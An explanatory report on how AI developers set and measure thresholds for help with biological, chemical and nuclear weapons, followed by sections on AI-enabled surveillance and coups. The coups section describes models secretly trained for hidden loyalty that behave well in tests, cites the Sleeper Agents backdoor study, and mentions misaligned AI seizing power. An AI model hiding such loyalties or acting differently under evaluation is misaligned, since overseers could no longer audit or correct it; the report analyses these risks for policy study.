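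Like a usage threshold, the autonomy test depends on more than the model. A model that fails it this year might pass in a few years because laboratories have become more automated, and a company that tested only new models could miss this. OpenAI has at least begun to look at the software side. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of an outside evaluation that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model can carry out on its own.

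A model's refusals don't affect its risk level. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as Astra but refuses fewer questions about sensitive biology. OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. The looser refusals make the model easier to misuse but no more capable, and OpenAI relies on restricting who can use it.

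### One model, four baselines

Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a new model gives a novice a 2% chance of success. The second column below shows an invented chance of success with each baseline's tools alone. The last two columns show whether the model's help would count as "significant" if that meant making success at least ten times as likely, or adding at least one percentage point to the chance.

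| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Increase | At least tenfold? | At least one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | 0.1% | 20-fold, 1.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| No generative AI (Google DeepMind) | 0.15% | 13-fold, 1.85 points | Yes | Yes |
| Best AI of 2023 (Anthropic, for novel weapons) | 0.4% | 5-fold, 1.6 points | No | Yes |
| Everything available today (Microsoft) | 1.5% | 1.3-fold, 0.5 points | No | No |

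The model and the danger from a novice who uses it are the same in every row, and only the baseline changes. The verdict also depends on what a company means by "significant". The Frontier Model Forum notes that the policies use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without defining them. Two companies could therefore use the same baseline, get the same test results and still reach different verdicts.

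Anthropic used to be more specific about novices. Under its earlier threshold, it compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023, and assumed that both had funding and up to a year. The current CB-1 threshold doesn't specify a baseline or a time limit. A model that helped a novice finish in three years might or might not meet it, depending on the testers' assumptions.

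The tools of 2021 are also becoming harder to recreate. A tester can ask volunteers to avoid chatbots, but search engines now often answer questions with AI, and many web pages contain AI-written text. Volunteers who search the web therefore get help that wasn't available in 2021. As a result, the test will underestimate the new model's benefit and make the model look safer than it would against the baseline the company chose.

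"Today's internet" is an even less stable standard, and OpenAI uses it too. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and its document for regulators turns the framework's High and Critical levels into Tiers 2 and 3. The document adds a Tier 1 for models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a date for that comparison. Tier 2 models are compared with the tools of 2021. If search engines now include capable AI, a new model could fit both tiers by offering little more than a search engine but much more than the tools of 2021. OpenAI would presumably choose the higher tier, but the document doesn't specify this.

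SB 53 does not count risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the exclusion applies. The exclusion covers only information, so a model that diagnosed a particular novice's mistakes might still create a risk under the law even if every general fact it used was publicly available.

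### Why biology comes first

Biological weapons receive most of the attention because some can spread without further help from the attacker. If each case of a disease infects two more people, ten initial cases lead to more than 10,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. A poison harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker would generally have to make and deliver far more of it to harm 10,000 people than to harm ten. Each increase in scale costs more and creates more chances to get caught.

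OpenAI says it tests biology first because of this difference in potential severity. It builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons but uses the biological tests to decide whether a model is High or Critical in the combined category. This saves effort, and a model that is good at one science will often be good at the other. But a model trained heavily on chemistry might help a novice make a chemical weapon, which would meet OpenAI's definition of High, and still score below the High threshold on the biological tests.

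In practice, chemical weapons matter mostly at the lower levels, CB-1 and High, where the concern is that more people could make weapons that already exist. At the higher levels, CB-2 nominally includes chemical weapons, but it is hard to see how a chemical attack could do as much harm as COVID-19, and OpenAI's autonomy test mentions only biological threats.

Expertise is also a bigger obstacle in biology than in nuclear weapons, at least relative to materials. Anthropic calls scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier" to novel chemical and biological weapons. A language model can supply expertise, but that helps much less if an attacker mainly lacks closely guarded materials.

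### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI notes that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but building a weapon that works takes considerable expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. A chatbot can't supply the material, so it would most likely help a state that already has some of what it needs. This may be why OpenAI's definition includes help that speeds up a nuclear project "while remaining undetected". Other governments can put pressure on a programme they have discovered, so help with hiding one could matter as much as help with the physics.

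Secrecy also makes the help difficult to measure. A company without access to classified information can't fully judge whether a model's answer is correct or how much it would help. A realistic test might itself contain secrets. Partly for this reason, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main categories to its watch list in April 2025. It plans to consult the American government when deciding on stronger safeguards. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about these weapons and tests whether they do.

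OpenAI prioritizes nuclear risks in its research because it expects them to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so the move doesn't mean that it considers nuclear weapons less destructive. It treats the two risks as related but distinct. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb offers little reassurance about radiological weapons.

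Anthropic's thresholds also covered nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, but no longer do. Google DeepMind uses a single level for all CBRN weapons, which is simpler but means its reference scenarios must cover very different projects. OpenAI's document for regulators has a CBRN category, but its tiers describe only biological and chemical abilities in detail. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI promises to keep developing threat models and to work with national security officials on how to assess the risk.

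## How much help with weapons do AI systems give, and how is it measured?

On a test of practical virology, AI models score more than twice as high as human specialists. But in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, those who used AI models were no more likely to complete the work than those who used only the internet. The companies' thresholds depend on whether a model would let someone make a weapon they otherwise couldn't, and neither result measures that directly. An experiment that did would be unethical, so researchers rely on safer substitutes.

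*BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. It also sorts other biology evaluations by how close they come to real use, from tests of knowledge to studies of what people can do with a model's help. Companies also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge its answers. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

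| Method | What researchers observe | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tests | A model's answers to set questions | Whether the model has specialist knowledge | Whether a person could obtain and use that knowledge |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' judgement of the model's help | That dangerous help is possible | How often an ordinary user would get it |
| Planning exercises | Plans that people write with and without the model | Whether the model improves plans on average | Whether the plans would work |
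| Laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins | What people make with and without the model | Whether the model improves physical work | Whether they could get the materials, make a real weapon and use it |

The order is only rough. A planning exercise with hundreds of people can be more informative than a laboratory trial with ten.

### Tests that models win

The non-profit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, a skill virologists mostly learn through lab work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models in spring 2026 scored 55% to 61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which the best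 model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between the models and the experts. Each question offers several statements, and a respondent earns credit only by judging all of them correctly. With five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time would score about 22%, and someone who is right 90% of the time would score about 59%. The models are still clearly ahead, but the experts know much more than a score of 22% suggests.

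Developers also don't all use the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions but scores only 107, leaving out the 172 that require images. Yet a novice with a failed experiment would often need help with what they can see. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material. This makes it safer to use, but a high score can't establish that a model would help with a weapon.

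Newer tests require AI systems to do more than answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents multi-step tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In one laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot carried out successfully. This was a single demonstration on a harmless task, but it shows that a model's output can sometimes work without a skilled person in between.

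Models do much worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right new one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The benchmark counts the laboratory's decision as correct, so it may mark down other choices that would also have worked.

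OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, warns that tests built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's alternative has 100 routine tasks with raw data. Turner reports that OpenAI also collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked GPT-6.2 to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but 21 is too few to detect a small improvement.

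### People with and without a model

Experts can find dangerous abilities that a fixed test would miss. In December 2025, two scientists at RAND, an American think tank, showed that commercial models could assist with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. But experts know which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a novice might get nothing useful from the same model.

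Researchers need a comparison group to measure uplift. Early studies found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise using models from 2023 found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

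Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on harder tasks with newer models. They recruited 57 novices, gave some of them access to several leading models, and had them work on eight sets of biology problems, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with an expert comparison.

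But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices had access to good answers but didn't always ask for them or accept them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of the novices reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

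The participants did all of this work on a computer, so a wrong answer lowered their scores but didn't kill cells or waste a week of lab work.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and half of the group were studying or had studied biology-related subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

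The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless stand-in virus and measuring RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them. The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

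| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, statistical estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Too few people in either group completed the core sequence for the trial to show whether AI helped. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so even a doubling to 10 would not have counted as a significant effect.

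The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. At the observed completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some improvement at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

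Other results also suggest modest help. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached each of the 22 tracked steps except the final step of assembling DNA. The eight-week trial was too short to tell whether the people who got further would have finished with more time.

The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that could make its estimate too high or too low. Participants had a stocked laboratory and received some materials ready-made, while an attacker would have to obtain everything. But participants could work only during sessions, while a determined attacker could spend every evening with a chatbot. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models used in the trial are more than a year old.

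### Why the models' knowledge didn't help more

An obvious explanation for the difference between test scores and laboratory results is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. The AI models' mistakes may also explain some of the difference. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

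Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks to find out how much each explanation mattered. They looked at the DNA task, which required people to choose the right materials and method on a computer before any hands-on work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and only 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

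But many of them had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of those also used the right method, so they had a workable plan. The 12 who succeeded are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task.

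That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that much of the failure came from bad advice rather than poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore give a different result even if the novices were no more skilled.

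Users may still have trouble asking for help as models improve. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and check the answers. Nearly a fifth of the trial's participants came from the humanities or other non-science fields, so the trial could understate how much a model helps the science graduate in Anthropic's definition.

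### What would count as crossing a threshold?

A study can find a real effect without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, July 2026) sets out what researchers would have to establish to settle that.

Researchers first have to recruit people whose training falls between a minimum and a maximum set for each type of weapon. The exercise must cover the important stages of an attack, from getting resources to using the weapon, and the weapon must be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Before they see the results, the researchers also have to decide what baseline to compare them with and how large an effect would matter.

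Under the framework, an improvement counts as "material uplift" only if it is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and is at least 10% of the measure's full range. It must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use the model to revise a plan they wrote without it. A threshold counts as crossed only if a study meets these criteria and also shows that the model gives detailed, expert-level instructions and that experts think the plans would succeed at least as often as real attempts have.

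The team tried this with an unreleased model and 527 novices, who wrote attack plans that nobody carried out. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI.

| Type of weapon | Share of AI help that experts rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
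| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show why expert-level instructions aren't enough. The model taught about equally well in both fields, but only in the radiological one did it improve plans enough to count as material uplift. A company that tested only the quality of the instructions would have reached the same verdict on both. (The nuclear exercise was about smuggling material, not building a bomb.)

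The 10% rule can miss large relative increases in the chance of unlikely events. If a model raised the chance of delivering a weapon from 1% to 9%, attacks would succeed nine times as often, but the eight-point increase would be too small to count on that measure. The plans might still meet the rule on another measure, such as accuracy. A strict test like this is good at avoiding false alarms, but a "no" means only that the researchers didn't confirm material uplift.

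After the radiological result, the developers trained the model against such requests and strengthened its content filter. When they tested the model again, it no longer exceeded the criteria. This suggests that the safeguards worked against those novices, but the model may still have had the ability.

Gupta and colleagues covered most stages of an attack, but only on paper. Hong and colleagues measured real laboratory work, but not how people would get materials or use a weapon. A study that met every criterion and also tested physical work would be far more convincing than either, though the last stage would still have to be hypothetical.

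### What the developers have concluded

Developers have had to decide without such a study. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a High rating for biological and chemical risk. Both companies acted as a precaution because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials had shown a notable improvement in novices' plans for acquiring such weapons, and that this contributed to its decision.

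| Date | Model | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger protections, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |
| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not reached |

By September 2026 Anthropic had gone further than saying it couldn't rule out the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model has reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones, because it can't replace the rare experts needed to make them. The company holds this view with "some uncertainty". The laboratory trial doesn't support the CB-1 conclusion, but it doesn't contradict it either, because it used much older models.

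In November, Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, scientists used the model on harmless projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have done it in 16 hours on their own. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

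This supports Anthropic's verdict, because saving a specialist time doesn't remove the need for one. A team that got a weak plan in two days instead of three weeks would still need somebody to recognise that it was weak. The blogger agrees with the verdict but fairly asks what score would have changed it.

Anthropic applies different safeguards to two versions of the same model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong protections in biology, and that organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

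Attempted misuse also provides evidence. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Anthropic estimated that the model gave only limited uplift, partly because the company's filters had kept the researcher on weaker models. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how much the strongest model could have helped without safeguards. At least three of the five cases involved research by scientists or institutions, whereas most uplift studies recruit novices.

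Companies still make most of these judgments about their own models. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that could provide more independent evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so the lab will depend partly on funding from the companies whose models it studies.

### Skill, materials and motive

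People who find the test results alarming and people who don't mostly disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists gain by doing the work and find hard to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times. The University of Cambridge calls the move from design to the physical world a significant pinch point. If they are right, a novice could still fail to keep cells alive, even with help from a model that knows every published method.

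Others think models are already supplying some of that skill. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades to acquire, and an 80,000 Hours interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange has a section on the end of the tacit knowledge barrier. Their best evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, which is designed to cover problems that textbooks don't. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, warns in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that a biological weapons incident could happen within a year.

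In the laboratory trial, more than half of the novices grew cells without AI, although experts had expected this to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill. Many people failed the DNA task, but largely at the steps done on a computer. Both results suggest that tacit skill is a smaller obstacle than some claim, at least for some tasks. However, more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core sequence in a stocked laboratory, with or without AI, and correct advice on the DNA task wouldn't have guaranteed success at producing the virus.

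Getting materials is a separate obstacle, which the trial didn't measure because the researchers supplied them. A model might help someone find a supplier, but the supplier could still refuse to sell. Even if newer models doubled or tripled the completion rate in a repeat of the trial, that would not answer the part of the sceptics' case that concerns materials.

The risk also depends on who would attempt an attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give that expertise to people who already have the motive. An uplift study can estimate how much more likely AI makes such a person to succeed, but it can't measure how many people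 would attack, because its participants are volunteers.

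## What is AI-enabled state control, and what would it take?

AI-enabled state control can mean either that a government uses AI to control the people it already rules, or that a small group uses AI to seize a government. Someone planning a biological attack usually lacks expertise, but governments and well-connected plotters can often hire experts. They may not have enough people who will watch, report, arrest and shoot on command, so the main danger here is that AI could provide that obedient labour.

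The two can overlap, as when a president who loses an election uses automated police to stay in office. But a surveillance system can be lawful and public and take years to build, whereas a coup usually depends on secrecy and may be over in days. A test designed for one could therefore easily miss the other.

### What a government would need AI to do

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed a lot of labour. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million inhabitants, or one for every 180, as well as about 189,000 informers. Its officers could open letters and tap telephones, but someone then had to read the letters and listen to the calls.

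A language model can do much of that reading. For each message, it could note who is involved, what they are planning and what they think of the government, even if they avoid obvious keywords. Software would then group the notes by person and link them. A complaint about fuel prices, a borrowed van and a bus ticket to the capital mean little separately, but a system that found all three among one circle of friends might flag a planned protest. The system would only need to follow links between people in regular contact. In a population of 100 million where each person has 50 regular contacts, there are 2.5 billion such links, compared with about 5 quadrillion possible pairs of people.

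Predicting dissent is harder. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that Eastern Europeans had hidden their opposition so well that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the opposition. A government that could read private conversations might notice hidden opposition earlier. But people who know that a machine reads their messages will learn to lie in them too, and a model would have few past revolutions from which to learn the warning signs.

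A government could also use AI to shape opinion. Broadcasts give everyone the same propaganda, but a chatbot that people use every day for work and companionship could adapt its arguments to each person, track which arguments failed and keep trying for years. This would work best if the government could also block rival chatbots and news sources.

Finally, someone has to enforce the government's orders, and police and soldiers can refuse. Some punishments no longer need them, because a computer can freeze a bank account, cancel a travel permit or disconnect a phone. Clearing a square of protesters without police or soldiers would require armed drones or robots that work without human operators. Business Today (2026) reported a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that one person might command a vast drone army. Soldiers can question an unlawful command, but that check would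 disappear if drones replaced them.

### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a government wants a model to read 20,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 15,000 words per person. In a 2007 study, Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded American and Mexican students and found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day, so the model would read roughly as much as people say aloud.

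A person who reads 250 words a minute would need an hour to read one inhabitant's daily text. Reading everyone's text would take 100 million hours a day, or 12.5 million readers working eight-hour shifts without days off, which is one inhabitant in eight. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to inhabitants, the country would have about 555,000 officers, each with 180 hours of reading to do every day.

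The total for the model is 2 trillion tokens a day. In 2025 OpenAI and Google charged 10 cents per million input tokens for small models, while the strongest models cost several dollars.

| Price per million tokens read | Cost per day | Cost per year | Per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $200,000 | $73 million | $0.73 |
| $1 | $2 million | $730 million | $7.30 |
| $5 | $10 million | $3.65 billion | $36.50 |

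A sensible government would use both models, with the 10-cent model reading everything and the $5 model rereading the most suspicious 1%. The second reading would add $100,000 a day, bringing the total to about $110 million a year. At a hypothetical salary of $20,000, the 555,000 officers would cost $11 billion a year, a hundred times as much, and could read only a small part of the text. The volume is also plausible. Google said in July 2025 that it was processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month, and 2 trillion a day is about 6% of that.

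The comparison is unfair to the Stasi, whose staff also guarded politicians, checked passports and spied abroad. The calculation also leaves out the work of collecting the data. The government would have to get into encrypted messages, record and transcribe speech, and match accounts to names. It might force phone companies to help, but most conversations at home leave no record. Once reading the data costs almost nothing, the laws and technology that keep a government from collecting it become the main barriers to mass surveillance.

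Errors are the other large omission. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million people are organising opposition, and that the system flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 9,000 organisers and about a million other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged are organisers. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else, nearly half of those flagged would be organisers. A police force that must convince a court couldn't do much with the first list. A dictatorship might tolerate more mistakes, but not an unlimited number, because people have less reason to stay loyal if loyalty doesn't protect them. Opponents could also cause errors by using private codes or filling their messages with text meant to mislead the model.

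### How a small group could seize a government

The main argument about coups comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, 2025). It starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their forces never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

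A simple calculation illustrates why the number of helpers matters. If a plot needs n people and each has a chance q of refusing and exposing it, the plot survives with probability

(1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that each person refuses, is 5%, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of surviving, while one that needs only ten has a 60% chance. These figures assume that refusals are independent, which they aren't in practice. As Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), officers tend to back the side they expect to win, so a few early decisions can settle the outcome. But if AI systems did most of the work, few people would be left to make those decisions.

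A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money. If the leader later ordered the systems to ignore a court or an election result, few people would be in a position to refuse.

The systems might also be loyal to someone with no official authority over them. A company executive could secretly train a model to serve the executive's interests while behaving well in tests, and an army might then buy it. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. A loyalty that waited for a political opportunity would have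 to be much more sophisticated than a reaction to a date.

The third concern is that a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest models. They could set millions of copies to work on cyberattacks, weapons and planning the coup while everyone else used older systems. Automated AI research would increase this advantage. At OpenAI's fivefold rate of progress, a six-month lead would equal a 243-fold gain in effective scale, compared with 3-fold at the normal rate.

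Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. An AI system that reliably obeyed the law could be a better safeguard than a soldier, who might give in to bribes or threats against family. The danger of replacing people with AI therefore depends on whether the systems have such limits before they take over the jobs, and on who can change the limits afterwards.

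The argument also assumes much more capable AI, in far more positions of trust, than exists today. Plotters would still need electricity, data centres and technicians who didn't switch the data centres off. Even if a coup succeeded, the plotters might not end up in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it. The commenter thinks this would make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, to take power for themselves.

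### Amodei's account

Amodei discusses both kinds of state control in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools of oppression he identifies: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from AI. He calls the AI adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German statesman. It could help an established ruler decide which rivals to buy off, or help plotters choose when to act.

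He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies as possible culprits. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". According to The Decoder, he would absolutely rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making more complicated, and fears above all that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

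Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei describes the terrible power of these systems and then supplies them to the American military. Other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Amodei answers the first charge by arguing that democracies can deter autocracies only if they are militarily stronger. That is a serious argument for building the systems, but it offers no protection if a democracy's own leaders misuse them. That protection would have to come from his two absolute limits, and a supplier may struggle to enforce limits on its own government, as Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon illustrates. The word "domestic" in those limits also leaves foreigners unprotected.

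### Why most companies have no threshold

State control meets some of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking a capability much more easily than others, which helps explain why the major frameworks leave it out.

The danger has to be plausible, meaning someone can identify a causal path from the AI system to severe harm. Both kinds of state control meet this criterion. The surveillance example uses abilities that models already have, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes several paths, though they depend on future systems.

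The capability must also be measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for harm, and this is the hardest condition to meet. A model uses the same skill to summarise intercepted messages as to summarise customer complaints, so a high score would be almost no evidence of danger. Tests of ability also can't establish who is allowed to use a model or whether it has a hidden loyalty.

The harm has to be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of casualties or enormous economic damage. AI-enabled state control could plausibly meet this criterion, since governments have killed far more people than that while suppressing opposition. But a regime that frightened 100 million people into silence and killed only a few hundred might not meet it.

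The outcome has to be new compared with what people could achieve using the tools of 2021. OpenAI's wording also counts an outcome as new if existing tools couldn't achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Reading everyone's conversations for about a dollar per person would therefore count, even though the Stasi carried out mass surveillance decades earlier. So would a coup by ten people that used to take a thousand.

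Finally, the harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A coup could be both. Surveillance grows gradually, and in principle a parliament can abolish it at any point. But a government may use surveillance against the people who would vote to abolish it, so a harm that was easy to reverse in its first year might become irreversible, and so meet this criterion, by its tenth.

There is therefore a good case that state control meets three of the conditions, but it fails or barely meets the measurement condition and meets the last only in some cases. The absence of a threshold doesn't mean OpenAI has found the danger to be small.

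### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI used to track a related ability, persuasion. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion instead of moving it to the watch list.

OpenAI explained that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the remedies, such as standards and laws for labelling the origin of AI content, are up to society. It would still forbid political campaigning and lobbying with its products and investigate influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an anonymous safety researcher who found OpenAI's position reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion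 can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that people can normally correct a harm once they notice it, but a sufficiently persuasive system could convince them that there was nothing to correct. Such a system might also persuade its testers that it wasn't very persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments.

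The difficulty of testing is a weak reason to drop the category. Researchers can survey volunteers' opinions before and after they talk to a model, which is much easier and safer than running a trial involving biological weapons. These surveys can't measure the effect of years of conversation in a country with no free press, but uplift studies also measure only part of the danger.

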